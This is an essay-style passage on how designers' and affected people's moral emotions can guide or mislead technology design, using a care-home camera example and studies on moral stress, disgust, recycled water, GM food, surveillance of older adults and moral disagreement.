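Many practitioners seem less engaged than this. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025) cites studies in which people who built machine-learning systems left ethics out of their work, even though some cared about it personally. For a master's thesis, *The Role of Moral Emotions among Software Engineers in Value-Decisions*, Prakash (2020) interviewed nine software engineers, who talked mostly about happiness and frustration. Two mentioned anger, but over a rejected idea and poor communication. Only one described guilt and compassion, when he imagined someone misusing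 what he had built or a customer losing all their money to credit card theft. Most of the nine didn't see emotions as a guide to values.

Nine people, eight of them from India, can't represent the profession, and what engineers say in an interview may not match what they feel at work. *Reconceptualizing the Notion of Values in Design Talk* questions whether researchers can identify people's values by asking about them, and examines what designers are doing when they answer. An engineer who says that emotions don't affect his decisions may be trying to sound professional. Rattay's weeks with the city's team are better evidence on this point, because she could compare what people said with what they put on the backlog.

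None of these studies compares products that designers made with and without attention to moral emotions. Researchers could test role-play in this way. *You are doing it wrong*, Rattay's (2024) doctoral thesis, presents a version in which people who work on sensor networks act out situations where someone needs care and the technology has limits. Researchers who compared teams with and without role-play should record the three results separately: which problems each team listed, which requirements it changed, and what happened to the residents. They should also decide beforehand how to judge a product that exposes fewer people but misses more falls, so that they can't later pick whichever standard favours the role-play.

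### What a designer's distress can mean

The toolkit made the city's team anxious. In Rattay's first week, Paul said she could tell them what they were doing wrong, and others seemed to assume that they were failing. Rattay and colleagues call this moral stress, meaning anxiety and unrest from being unsure whether you can fulfil your moral obligations. They take the term from research on managers. Researchers who study nurses call it moral distress.

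According to Rattay and colleagues, moral stress always accompanies efforts to make people more sensitive to ethics, and it is a sign of growth rather than failure. Their study followed one team and had no comparison group, so it can't establish that the stress is always present. Calling the stress a sign of growth may reassure a conscientious team, but a team building something terrible could be just as anxious, so it is more useful to ask what a particular person is distressed about.

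The definition suggests that a designer may be distressed because something about the product seems wrong, or because she lacks the time, authority or help to do what she should. Paul's worry about fines was mainly about the product, while Nadine's was about her role. The toolkit's designers recommended that each team choose someone for this role, which the article calls "Ethics Owner", and she said that the title felt heavy. She might have felt this even if the route planner had been harmless, because the job made one person responsible for the whole team's moral decisions.

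Johan, the project manager, described projects that met every regulation but that his gut feeling told him were a bad idea. The workshops had taught the team to take such feelings seriously, but a manager had to make the decision. Senior managers wanted an internal version of ChatGPT, and the team kept asking who it was for. The project was questionable if nobody needed it, but if it had a good purpose that nobody had explained, the problem was poor communication. The team could have felt the same frustration in either case.

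An organisational problem can also be a moral one. A company that tells its engineers to look for wrongs but gives them no power to correct any is arguably treating them unfairly. It is also likely to sell products with faults that its staff had already noticed.

The care-home engineer's colleagues could ask him to imagine that the company had given him more time and the authority to stop the test. If he says he would stop it at once, he is probably distressed about both the filming and his lack of power. If he says he wouldn't know what to do, he may be facing a real dilemma between privacy and safety, which more authority wouldn't resolve. If he says he would feel better with the manager making the decision, his colleagues should be careful, because he might stop feeling responsible while the resident still turned to the wall.

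They could also ask which emotion he has. *Negative moral emotions as the affective component of moral distress* (*Nursing Ethics*, 2026) argues that theories of moral distress have neglected its emotional side and should specify that side in terms of negative moral emotions. This seems useful for designers too. If the engineer feels guilty, he presumably thinks he is doing something wrong himself. If he is indignant, his colleagues can ask whether he objects to how the company treats the resident or how it treats him. If he is only exhausted because he has tested four devices this week, he needs a rest, though the filming may still be wrong.

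Sometimes distress comes from an impossible standard. One of the city's principles, for example, was that the use of data should benefit everybody, and the team tended to judge itself by an ideal reading of such principles. Sarah, the team lead, sensibly said that the route planner's first version couldn't work for everyone and that the team should tell the public so. Thorie's guilt about her energy use seems to have had a similar cause. It faded when she stopped thinking of herself as either sustainable or not, although her home presumably still used energy.

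The remedies differ too. Nadine's colleagues eased her burden by reviewing each other's work and debating difficult points kindly, and Rattay and colleagues recommend that organisations also hold sessions where people can talk about how ethics work affects them. These measures could help Nadine a great deal and still leave the pavement software just as easy to misuse. Cancelling the software would have removed Paul's worry but left Nadine with the same job on the next project.

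A company shouldn't judge its ethics programme by how calm its engineers are. Research on moral stress, which Rattay and colleagues review, suggests that people often cope by taking a narrower view of their responsibilities. Some avoid morally difficult situations or change jobs. The engineer, for example, could feel much better after asking a colleague to watch the monitor, even if the moral problem remained.

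## When do moral feelings about a technology mislead?

The engineer could come to feel better about the camera without anything changing for the resident. People can also be appalled by a technology that wrongs nobody. Prejudice and bad moods explain some of these errors, as they do with moral feelings about anything else, but technologies add difficulties of their own. A technology may be unlike anything people have learned to respond to emotionally, it may affect thousands of people at once or do harm that nobody sees, and it may change the feelings of the people who judge it.

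### Is there wisdom in repugnance?

People learn their emotional habits from familiar cases. They tend to react to something new as they would to the familiar thing it resembles, even though the resemblance may be morally irrelevant.

The best-known defence of moral repugnance comes from the bioethicist Leon Kass, who called for a ban on human cloning after news of the cloned sheep Dolly broke in 1997. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) concedes that revulsion is not an argument, but he thinks that in crucial cases it expresses wisdom people can't fully put into words. He argues that hardly anyone could fully justify their horror at father-daughter incest or at eating human flesh, yet we don't distrust the horror for that reason. He concludes that widespread repugnance is prima facie evidence of a violation, and that the burden of proof falls on anyone who dismisses it as timidity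 or superstition.

Kass denies that people recoil from cloning because it is new. He gives no evidence for this, but we can test it by looking at familiar things that share cloning's features. Identical twins are genetic copies of each other, and hardly anyone finds them repugnant. Kass would reply that twins occur by chance, whereas someone would choose a clone's genes. If that choice repels people, they should also recoil from parents who plan their child's whole life before the birth. Many people disapprove of such parents, but few find them repugnant. Novelty may well explain part of the reaction to cloning.

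Kass also has more ordinary objections, for example that people would always compare a clone with the original and that the first attempts would be an unethical experiment on the child. These may be good reasons, but someone who felt no repugnance could accept them too.

Nussbaum (2004) points out in *Hiding from humanity* that many people have felt repugnance at Jews, at mixed-race couples and at disabled people in public places. If Kass says that this repugnance was wise, she argues, his view is monstrous. If he says it wasn't, he needs a criterion for telling wise repugnance from unwise, and he doesn't offer one. She adds that most of his examples, such as rape and murder, involve harm to someone who hasn't consented, so we can recognize that they are wrong without relying on disgust.

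The dilemma isn't decisive by itself, because people have been indignant at mixed-race couples too, and Nussbaum wants to keep indignation. But she also has an argument specific to disgust, which she describes, drawing on the psychologist Paul Rozin, as revulsion at contamination rather than a sense of danger. People will eat a poisonous mushroom once the poison is gone, but they refuse even a sterilised cockroach. In another experiment, people sniffed the same smell from two vials, and they usually liked it if they thought it came from cheese but found it repellent if they thought it came from faeces. Disgust depends on what people think a thing is and where it has been, so it can persist when they know the thing is harmless.

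Indignation is a response to a wrongful harm, and people can give each other reasons for it. In Reason's interview *Discussing Disgust*, Nussbaum says that a parent whose child has been murdered can persuade others to share her anger, but that someone disgusted by gay men has no reasons that could persuade anyone else. She believes that disgust is ultimately a way of hiding from our own animal nature. A reviewer of *Hiding from Humanity* in Metapsychology objects that it might be a way of acknowledging that nature. This is a fair objection to her explanation of disgust, but the sterilised cockroach is a problem for Kass whether Nussbaum or the reviewer is right.

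### Recycled water and modified food

Studies of particular technologies let us compare people's reactions with the facts. Rozin, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *Psychological aspects of the rejection of recycled water*, surveyed 2,680 people in five American cities, mostly at train stations. Asked whether they would drink recycled water that was certified safe, 49% said yes, 13% said no and the rest were uncertain. About 400 of them also rated, from 0 to 10, how willing they were to drink various kinds of water. Tap water averaged 7.0, while sewage that had been boiled, evaporated and condensed into pure water averaged 5.0.

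The researchers explain this by a "contagion heuristic", the intuition that once two things have touched, each keeps something of the other. Some people think of what remains as a substance that washing or filtering can remove. Others think of it as a permanent essence, so no amount of treatment will satisfy them. NPR's *Why cleaned wastewater stays dirty in our minds* (2011) reports that people accept water from a river that has mingled with an upstream town's sewage, because they think of the river as natural. Yet Haddad points out that putting treated water into a river can make that water dirtier.

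A reluctant drinker could reply that treatment plants sometimes break down and certificates are sometimes wrong. The survey can't rule out this worry, because people's ratings of their willingness to drink the water don't show what concerned them. Presumably few of them thought drinking it would be *wrong*. So the survey shows how disgust can outlast a danger, but it is only indirect evidence about moral feelings.

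Genetically modified (GM) food is a better test, because many people object to it morally. In *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) found it surprising that Americans opposed it so strongly while knowing little about it. Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers in their survey, 64% opposed GM food. Of these opponents, 71% agreed that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". Scott and colleagues call these people absolutists. All participants imagined someone eating genetically modified tomatoes, apples, tuna or milk, and rated their own disgust from 1 to 9. Absolutists averaged 5.5, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6.

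Disgust also predicted support for legal restrictions after the researchers controlled for people's beliefs about risks and benefits. But disgust doesn't accompany every strong moral objection. For fishing that kills dolphins, anger distinguished the absolutists from other opponents, and disgust did not. A later survey of 1,599 people by Inbar, Scott and Rozin, in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, found similar attitudes in Europe, where 93% of French opponents and 87% of German ones said the consequences didn't matter to them.

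In *No Absolutism Here*, Gray and Schein (2016) doubt that moral absolutists are really indifferent to consequences. Most of us would say that child prostitution should be illegal however great its benefits, but we say this because we can't imagine it without harm to children. Gray and Schein reanalysed the American data and found that perceived risk predicted support for restrictions far better than disgust did, even among absolutists. Their headline figure of 30 times better is too high, because their calculation exaggerates the difference when two predictors overlap. A method that allows for the overlap gives a ratio of about four or five to one in the whole sample. Even that ratio doesn't show whether the perceived risk came before the support for restrictions, because people who dislike something tend to judge it riskier.

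It's also possible that the feeling wasn't disgust. *Measurement is the core disgust problem* (Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues, 2018) argues that people call things "disgusting" when they are merely upset by them. In an earlier study, members of the same group asked people how strongly unpleasant situations made them feel like gagging, among other reactions. The gagging scores were unrelated to attitudes to GM food. The best predictor of those attitudes was how "creeped out" people felt, which the researchers interpret as sensitivity to an uncertain threat. In their newer data, the thought of GM food mainly made people worried and suspicious.

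This makes the opponents look more reasonable. Worry about an uncertain threat is a sensible reaction to something new, although it is a better reason to test the product than to ban it. A finding in the survey by Scott and colleagues also supports this view. In three of the four scenarios, people were more disgusted if the eater didn't know that the food was modified. The eater's ignorance affects consent but not contamination, and the researchers suspect that people were reacting to deception by the sellers.

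A design team can therefore ask what would remove someone's unease. If a colleague objects to the floor sensor but a year of safety records would reassure him, he is worried about a risk. If he can't say what would reassure him, the team should ask what the sensor reminds him of. People can also be too relaxed about a new device because it resembles something harmless. A camera that looks like a smoke alarm might not bother the residents.

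### One victim and many

Moral feelings may also respond more to individual people than to numbers. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) starts from the observation that people give more to an identifiable victim than to statistical ones. In field experiments, the researchers taught people about this discrepancy or prompted them to notice it. People then gave less to identifiable victims but no more to statistical victims, so total giving fell. If the same thing happened in a design team, showing the engineer a table of forty residents might weaken his sympathy for the one he saw without giving him any for the other thirty-nine.

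Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, tested four possible causes of people's greater concern for identifiable victims. The most important was that when a victim is identifiable, we can usually save a high proportion of the people at risk. Rescuing the only child in a well saves everyone in the well, while preventing one of a thousand accidents hardly changes the total. The more usual explanation is that sympathy needs someone to sympathise with.

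The effect of identifying a victim is now in doubt. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 2007 work, by Maier and colleagues (2024), who found no sign that identifying the victim mattered. It explained 0.0% of the variation in their results, with an uncertainty range reaching only 0.3%. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) closely repeated another well-known experiment, in which identifying a victim had increased donations only when there was a single victim. With 2,003 American participants, they too found no support for the effect.

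So a design team has little reason to expect that a name and a photograph will make people care more. But these failures don't show that people's feelings grow with the number of victims. Donations are a poor measure of how bad people think something is. If people give as much for one victim as for a thousand, the number may not affect their feelings, or they may realise that five dollars does about the same amount of good in either case.

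Compassion can also weaken as the number of victims grows, which psychologists call compassion fade. According to *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, this happens with environmental problems too, but only among people who don't consider themselves environmentalists. Perhaps people who already care about a problem are better able to keep caring as it grows. If so, a team might do better to include someone who works with many residents than to choose a more moving photograph.

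Even a very caring engineer's feelings can't grow in proportion to the numbers involved in a successful product. In the earlier example, the camera showed a nurse 292 pictures of half-dressed residents a year. If the company sold it to 500 similar homes, nurses would see 146,000 such pictures a year. The engineer can't be 500 times as indignant. If better software then halved the false alarms, it would prevent 73,000 pictures a year, but he might feel exactly the same.

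He could reasonably answer that he was never trying to count. If it is wrong to film this woman, it is wrong whether or not the same thing happens in 499 other homes, and his indignation fits each case. The team errs when it treats the strength of his feeling as a measure of how common the problem is. It would do better to use his reaction to identify what is wrong with a picture, and then count how many pictures have that problem.

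Thinking about one case and multiplying doesn't work so well when large numbers create a new kind of problem. A company that knows when everyone in a city comes home has a power over them that a neighbour who notices when you come home does not. Nobody would discover that power by thinking only about the one neighbour.

### Harms that nobody sees

Wind turbines give a simple example of a harm that designers didn't anticipate. Engineers designed them mainly for sustainability, according to Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (*Value Change and Technological Design*, 2023). Studies later found that the noise can annoy people who live nearby and damage their health, including their mental health. Neighbours could hear the turbines, but someone who was sleeping badly might not have known why, and an engineer who lived elsewhere had no noise to react to.

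A harm can escape notice because it is rare. Suppose the floor sensor's cable trips one resident in a thousand each year. A team that tests the sensor for a year with forty residents has about a 4% chance of seeing an accident (1 − 0.999^40). If 500 homes with a total of 20,000 residents used the sensor, it would cause about twenty accidents a year.

Other harms are spread too thinly for anyone to mind. If each home has ten false alarms a night and a nurse spends two minutes on each, the 500 homes together lose about 167 hours of nursing every night, but no nurse will be indignant about two minutes. Some harms also come later. The sensor records how often people get up at night, and an insurer might buy those records in ten years. Until then, there is nothing to see that would prompt a moral feeling, as there is when the resident turns to the wall.

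A lack of unease is reassuring only if people would probably have felt uneasy had something been wrong. Suppose a team initially thinks a device is as likely to be harmful as harmless, and its engineers feel uneasy about 10% of harmless devices. If the harm would be easy to see, they might feel uneasy about 90% of harmful devices. In that case, when they feel no unease about the device, the chance that it is harmful falls from 50% to 10%. But if the harm would be almost invisible, they might feel uneasy about only 12% of harmful devices, and the chance would fall only to just over 49%.

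People may also feel no unease about harms they can see. Nussbaum points out that racism, sexism and greed can damage a society yet disgust few people, because they are widespread and even popular.

The best defence of emotions here is that they can respond to a report as well as to a scene, much as a novel horrified Wilma. A nurse who reads that the cable tripped twenty people may be appalled, and her reaction could help get it fixed. But somebody has to collect the accident records first, and they can't wait for a feeling to prompt them.

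Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend testing new technologies on a small scale, with questionnaires and focus groups, and continuing to monitor them after launch. But questionnaires reveal only what people have noticed. Everyone was happy with the sensor, so someone would have to compare falls in homes with and without it to find the problem with the cable.

### How technologies change the feelings people judge them by

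Even when people notice what a technology does, the technology may have influenced how they feel about it. Philosophers who study *technological mediation* argue that technologies help to shape how people perceive the world and act in it. Kudina (2023), in *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology*, uses an example from Peter-Paul Verbeek's work on ultrasound scans in pregnancy. The way the fetus appears on the screen influences how parents think about its future and what they consider themselves responsible for. The scan therefore helps to frame the moral decisions that parents use it to make.

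Kudina thinks technologies can also change what values mean to people. Glass office doors, for example, make workers expect openness from each other and care less about privacy. If people judge the doors by these new expectations, the doors will look better than they would have before anyone installed them.

The engineer's first reaction was already mediated by technology, since he saw the resident on a monitor. If the software had drawn a green box around her labelled "standing", he might have paid less attention to her face. But mediation doesn't always mislead. A microscope changes what people see and helps them learn about bacteria, and without the monitor the engineer wouldn't have known about the towel. The team won't find a reaction that no technology has influenced, so it should ask which morally relevant facts the display reveals or hides.

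Technologies can also change feelings by being around for a long time, because repeated exposure weakens many reactions. Psychologists call this habituation. Kass complains that films and jokes have "softened up" the public to cloning, and that people have grown accustomed to in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and surrogate pregnancy. He quotes Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov, who says that man gets used to everything. But habituation can also correct a mistaken reaction, as when people stop minding recycled water that is clean. Nemeroff, Rozin and colleagues (2020), in *Psychological barriers to urban recycled water acceptance*, suggest that "adaptation insensitivity", a failure to take account of how people adapt, contributes to the resistance to recycled water.

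Changes like these can add up to what philosophers of technology call value change. Van Der Weij and colleagues describe several kinds. A value can become newly relevant to a product, as health did to wind turbines, or it can gain priority over another value. Car designers, for example, used to focus on protecting drivers and passengers but have gradually paid more attention to pedestrians and cyclists. Emotions may cause some of these changes. If social media makes people feel threatened, they may care more about security and start to favour different policies, perhaps including ones about social media.

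Companies can also design products to produce or suppress particular feelings. Suppose the care-home camera were shaped like a small owl and the residents grew fond of it. They would be responding to the owl shape, so their fondness would not be evidence about who was watching.

In *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, Farina argues that if artificial intelligence systems could accurately recognise and influence people's emotions, they could interfere with how people decide what to do, and so with their autonomy. She distinguishes manipulation from ordinary influence. If you want to run regularly, a friend who invites you to join her and tells you she wants to help is influencing you. Iago manipulates Othello by making him jealous with lies and hiding his reasons. Following Michael Klenk, Farina adds that manipulation doesn't require a plan, since carelessness about the other person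 can be enough.

Farina accepts that emotion recognition is still unreliable outside the laboratory, and her argument is mainly about systems that may overcome this. But even a crude system could already mislead a design team. If the camera played soft music whenever it detected distress and stopped when the resident's face relaxed, she might never turn to the wall again. A survey would then find her calm, although the company would still be filming her undress.

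Using such a system could also be kind. Farina mentions people who would welcome help controlling an intense emotion that might endanger them. A resident with dementia who panics at night may be much better off with the music. If the home uses it, the system should at least record what upset her before the music started. Otherwise the home will lose the best evidence that something needs to change.

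### Moral learning or mere adaptation?

Suppose the camera has been in the bedroom for a year, and the resident no longer turns to the wall. She may have learned that the camera is acceptable, or she may only have got used to it.

Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, says that a change in people's values may be moral progress, moral regress or morally neutral, and that sometimes we don't yet know how to judge it. He suggests thinking of values as beliefs about what is good, so that a change in values is justified when the change in belief is justified, for example by new information or experience. On this view, the resident has learned something if her reaction changed because she found out something relevant, but has merely adapted if it changed only through repetition or because she saw no alternative.

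The team could look for several kinds of evidence:

| Question | If she has learned | If she has only adapted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What does she know now that she didn't know before? | Only the nurse on duty sees a picture, and only after an alarm | Nothing relevant |
| Would she mind if an engineer at the company could watch too? | Yes | Probably no more than she minds the nurse |
| How does she react after two months at her daughter's house? | She still doesn't mind the camera | She may turn to the wall again |
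| What does she choose if the home offers her a floor sensor for free? | She may well keep the camera | She may well take the sensor |
| What do new residents think when someone tells them what she knows? | Many of them agree with her | Most of them still object |

The question about the engineer, a version of Deonna and Teroni's test, is probably the most useful. It checks whether the woman being watched still distinguishes between acceptable and unacceptable watching. Someone who has learned to trust the nurses should still object to strangers watching her. If she no longer minds who watches, she may have stopped expecting privacy.

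None of these tests is conclusive. She might keep the camera out of habit, or still not mind it after two months away because she has given up on privacy for good. The comparison with new residents has a deeper problem. Van de Poel thinks moral knowledge may require relevant experience, or at least become more reliable with it. If so, a new resident could hear everything she has learned and still lack what she gained from living with the camera. The team could let the new residents try it for a month, but then they might get used to it too.

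The residents' feelings may also not have changed at all. Van de Poel describes Cristina Bicchieri's idea of *pluralistic ignorance*, in which the members of a group all dislike a norm but follow it because each believes the others approve. Forty residents could each hate the camera and say nothing because each thinks the others are happy with it. To find this out, staff would have to ask each resident in private.

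Knowing why a reaction changed doesn't settle whether the new one is right. If the company falsely told the resident that only the nurse could see her, her change of mind would be justified but mistaken. Someone may get used to recycled water without learning anything about it and still end up with a reaction that suits the facts. IVF is a harder case. Kass regards people's growing comfort with it as a loss, but many of them may have changed their minds after meeting families who had used it. That would be learning of the kind van de Poel describes, though Kass could reply that happy families don't show that the practice is right.

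To use any of these tests, the team needs a record of how people first reacted, so that it can tell what changed. The first reactions aren't necessarily the correct ones, since they may reflect novelty, just as later reactions may reflect habituation. Residents who move in after the camera is installed may have no first reaction to it separate from their reaction to the home as a whole, so the team would need to ask people in homes without cameras.

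The team may still be unsure after a year. Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend designing products so that people can adjust them when values change. A camera that staff can unscrew from the wall would be easier to reconsider than a system the home had planned its night shifts around. If the home has already dismissed two night nurses because of the camera, it may be unable to switch it off, even if it turns out that the residents were right at first.

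## Whose moral experience counts when people disagree?

The resident's daughter knows about the camera too, and she is relieved it is there. She lives two hours away, and last winter her mother lay on the floor for most of a night. The daughter is as indignant at the idea of removing the camera as her mother is at its presence. Both are responding to something real, but they can't both be right about whether the home should keep the camera.

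*Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology* (Berridge and Wetle, 2019) describes ten pairs like this. The mothers lived alone and received Meals on Wheels, which delivers food to people who have trouble leaving home. The interviewer spoke to each mother and one of her adult children separately. Six mothers and seven children were open to a device that tracks the mother's location, three mothers and six children to activity sensors, and one mother and seven children to cameras. Whenever a pair disagreed about a device, the child was the one who favoured it. We can't tell from ten pairs how common such disagreements are, and none of the pairs had lived with the devices.

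### When should you become less confident?

Suppose you and a friend each work out your share of a restaurant bill in your heads. You get $43 and she gets $49, and you have been right equally often in the past. Nearly everyone agrees that you should now be less sure of your answer. *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* (Vavova 2014) defends a view called conciliationism, which applies the same reasoning to morality. If you have good reason to think that someone is as likely to be right as you are (your "epistemic peer"), her disagreement is evidence that you have made a mistake. The better your reason for thinking she is a peer, the more your confidence should fall.

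Peers needn't be equal in every respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists evidence, background knowledge, bias, attention and time among the things that matter, and one person's advantages may cancel out another's. Even someone who is better placed should often become less confident after a disagreement. Suppose the mother is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions of this kind and the daughter about 80%, and that their errors are independent. The mother is right and the daughter wrong 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.2), and the reverse happens 8% of the time (0.1 × 0.8). So when they disagree, the mother is right only 69% of the time (18 out of 26).

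The mother can't escape this by reasoning that her daughter must be a poor judge of cameras because the camera is wrong. Conciliationists say that when you assess someone's reliability on a question, you should set aside your own answer and your reasons for it. But Vavova points out that this also limits how many of our moral beliefs disagreement can undermine. If someone didn't think pain was bad, you would have to set aside so many of your moral beliefs that you would have no grounds left for considering him a peer. She thinks conciliationism requires us to suspend judgement mainly on hard questions, such as whether the death penalty is ever justified.

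The camera looks like one of the hard questions. The mother and daughter probably can't dismiss each other as moral strangers, since the pairs Berridge and Wetle interviewed had very similar ideas of what privacy is. But their disagreement combines several questions. The mother is better placed to know what the camera would stop her from doing. One woman in the study said she would be afraid to take forbidden food from the refrigerator, and most of the mothers worried about the privacy of romantic relationships. The daughter may know more about how badly the last fall could have ended. Neither is obviously better at weighing these concerns against each other, so both should become less confident about how to weigh them.

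The daughter should also be careful about predicting what her mother will mind. All ten adult children expected their mothers not to understand how the devices worked, but every mother could explain them. Three of the children were already considering a camera and said it wouldn't affect their mother's privacy at all, but their mothers strongly opposed cameras because of privacy.

Sometimes people disagree less once they have experience with a technology. *Dilemmas in the usage* quotes a son who installed a camera in his mother's room and then felt uncomfortable watching her change clothes. The daughter's relief comes from thinking about the alarm, and she might feel differently after watching the monitor for an afternoon.

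Even if mother and daughter both suspend judgement, the home still has to decide whether to switch the camera on tonight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who can't tell whether surgery or medication is better. She can suspend judgement, but if she keeps thinking for days, she has in effect decided against surgery. Similarly, if the camera is already running, putting off the decision leaves it on, as the daughter wants.

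### What do affected people notice?

Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, asks you to imagine being hired to make a city block accessible to people with physical disabilities. If you have no such disability, you may know less about what needs to change than someone who does, even if you are the official expert. According to standpoint epistemology, people with less social power can have an advantage in understanding how that power works. They may have more evidence, because they encounter obstacles that others don't, and they may have developed better habits of attention.

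Toole distinguishes this advantage from a *standpoint*, which people achieve by reflecting critically, usually together, on how power affects what they and others know. Outsiders can achieve one too. In the care home, one resident might notice that a nurse no longer knocks. If several residents compared notes, they might discover that all the nurses stopped knocking when the cameras arrived. A designer could learn this by listening to them, but she probably wouldn't find it in the statistics on falls.

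Walter and Mossner (2026) make a stronger claim in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, that some knowledge of oppression depends on emotions that only people living with oppression have, so outsiders can never fully acquire that knowledge. Their main opponent is Lidal Dror, who imagines Jane, a white activist who knows practically all the facts about anti-Black racism in the United States. Dror grants that Jane doesn't know how it feels to experience racism, but he denies that this puts her at much of a disadvantage in understanding how racism works.

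Walter and Mossner reply with the example of sexual harassment. Someone who has never experienced it could learn a list of typical cases, such as groping, catcalling and standing too close. But if he then hears a man tell a woman that she should use her nice smile more often, he can't tell from his list whether that is harassment too. Walter and Mossner argue that people who have lived with harassment can recognise new forms of it, while he would have to keep asking. This is a good argument against relying on checklists, including in design teams. It is less convincing as an argument that no outsider could learn to recognise new cases, since a perceptive friend might become quite good at it. A design team doesn't have to settle this question, because if affected people tend to notice problems sooner, that is enough reason to consult them.

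The team also has to ask more than one group. In *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, professional caregivers say that monitoring in clients' homes makes them feel mistrusted. The night nurses may have less power than the company but more than the residents, and using the camera could wrong them in ways that neither the company nor the residents would notice.

### How being affected can mislead

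Dror also argues that marginalised people can have misleading experiences and suffer from false consciousness, which roughly means accepting ideas that help keep them marginalised. A resident who has learned all her life not to be a burden may believe that she has no right to complain. Walter and Mossner accept that affected people's experiences can be misleading, and claim only that these people's position gives them access to something others lack.

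Emotions can resist false consciousness. The philosopher Alison Jaggar used the term "outlaw emotions" for emotions that conflict with the dominant views a person has absorbed. Silva (2021), in *The Epistemic Role of Outlaw Emotions*, gives the example of Raquel, who lives in a society without the concept of sexual harassment. When a stranger squeezes her body, some of her friends are excited for her and others are jealous. She believes she ought to be flattered, and partly is, but she is also angry and uneasy. Through her anger, she seems to notice something that she misses because of her beliefs. Yet, as Silva notes, her anger would probably be unfitting if the man was visually impaired and had touched her by accident.

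On the usual view, emotions directly justify beliefs. Silva argues that this view can't easily explain how Raquel could be justified in believing that the man did wrong, because so many of her other beliefs conflict with her anger that they would always defeat the justification. This is a harder version of Fred's problem because Raquel's society gave her those conflicting beliefs. A design team could make a similar mistake with the residents. One mother in Berridge and Wetle's study suspected that a woman in her position might not like constant checks, but later said that perhaps she should feel appreciated. If a resident said this about the camera, the team should ask whether she was still uneasy before recording a change of mind.

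Having something at stake can bias people too. *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* points out that parents and children are likely to want different things because the risks and benefits of monitoring differ for them. The daughter's relief is partly relief from her own worry. Her mother may have a reason to play down her falls, since older people in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* feared that children who knew too much would tell them they could no longer live at home.

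If the team ignored everyone with a stake, it would lose the people who know most, so it could instead ask them to imagine themselves in the other person's position. One adult child told Berridge and Wetle that they wanted the technology as a caregiver but wouldn't want it if they were their mother. If the daughter said the same, her relief would be weaker evidence that the camera is acceptable to the person it films.

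### Epistemic injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "epistemic injustice" for wronging someone in their capacity as a knower. The daughter commits this kind of injustice if she dismisses her mother's objection because she assumes that old women can't understand cameras. It would be an injustice even if her mother turned out to be wrong about the camera, because the daughter's reason for not believing her was prejudice.

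Projects can have this problem before designers speak to anyone. In *Designing for Justice*, Hamm, van den Brink and van de Ven (2024) imagine a mother, Nadia, who uses a parenting advice app called Baby+. She reads that her baby should be able to eat solid food by now, but the baby gagged on it two days ago, and she starts to feel insecure. The project's founders had already decided what health meant and how to measure it. Hamm and colleagues argue that even designers who consult users often keep such starting values unchanged and judge the finished product by them.

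Nadia could be mistaken, since a baby who gags once may still be ready for solid food. But if her experience turns out to be relevant, it should be able to change how the project measures success. Suppose the camera company measures success only by the percentage of falls detected. It could let residents choose the camera's colour and position, adopt every suggestion, and still report success even if all forty of them hated the camera.

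### From justified belief to a product for everyone

Even if a designer is justified in believing that eating meat is wrong, that doesn't entitle her to give the care home a refrigerator that locks whenever someone puts a sausage in it. The residents have their own moral views, and they can't easily buy another refrigerator. Van de Poel says in his slides that it is "morally unjust" to consider only designers' values, because designs also affect other people. That reason holds even if the designers' beliefs are well justified.

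Political philosophers discuss a similar problem about laws using the idea of *public justification*, which says that people who must live under a rule are owed reasons for it that they can assess from their own point of view. Some versions require everyone to share the same reasons, while others require only that each person has a good enough reason of her own. Someone who dislikes a phone can usually buy a different one, but a resident who dislikes a bedroom camera can't easily move out, so the camera is more like a law than a phone is. The demand for justification also applies to removing the camera, since a resident who wants it would lose it because someone else objected.

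The engineer doesn't meet the demand just by saying "I felt it was wrong". Katherine could say the same about two men kissing, and the daughter could say it about removing the camera.

The resident's own feelings are different, because they can be part of what is wrong. Walter and Mossner argue that whether a remark counts as sexual harassment or flirtation depends partly on how the recipient experiences it. Similarly, if the camera humiliates the resident every evening, her daughter can recognise this as a harm without agreeing that the camera is wrong. The engineer's shame doesn't harm the resident, so it matters to the decision mainly as evidence.

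The engineer's feeling can count for something as testimony. Dror says that once people report feeling hurt or excluded, their feelings become evidence that others can use. Colleagues who know the engineer's record might reasonably believe him before he can explain why he feels as he does. But the residents and their families don't know his record, and many philosophers think there is something unsatisfactory about accepting a moral conclusion only because someone else says so. His testimony seems enough to justify pausing a test for a day, but it isn't enough to justify taking a fall detector away from forty people.

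For that, the engineer should give an argument. He could say that the resident can't tell who is watching or stop the filming. The daughter can check whether this is true, ask whether a switch would help, and explain why she thinks the risk of a fall matters more. The engineer may still know through his indignation that the filming is wrong, as Hutton's view allows, but the others no longer have to trust his indignation to assess what he says.

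This requirement favours people who are good at arguing. Raquel doesn't have a word for what happened to her, and a resident with dementia may only be able to push the camera away. So the team should help people work out what they object to, and notice what kind of criticism others make of their emotions. *Contested Emotions* distinguishes criticising an emotion as unfitting from criticising it for breaking social norms or clashing with cultural values. If the daughter says that her mother ought to be grateful, she is appealing to a norm about how old people should behave, and hasn't given a reason to think the filming is harmless.

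Van de Poel doesn't expect people to agree about values, but he thinks they might agree about what counts as a proper argument. The mother and daughter could probably agree that it matters who can see the pictures, and that it doesn't matter whether the engineer likes the manager.

### Dams, bargains and agreements

Design teams need some way of reaching a decision when people still disagree. Van de Poel describes several, and each treats people who are outnumbered or absent differently:

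| Procedure | A few people who object strongly | Groups that nobody consults | Future people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
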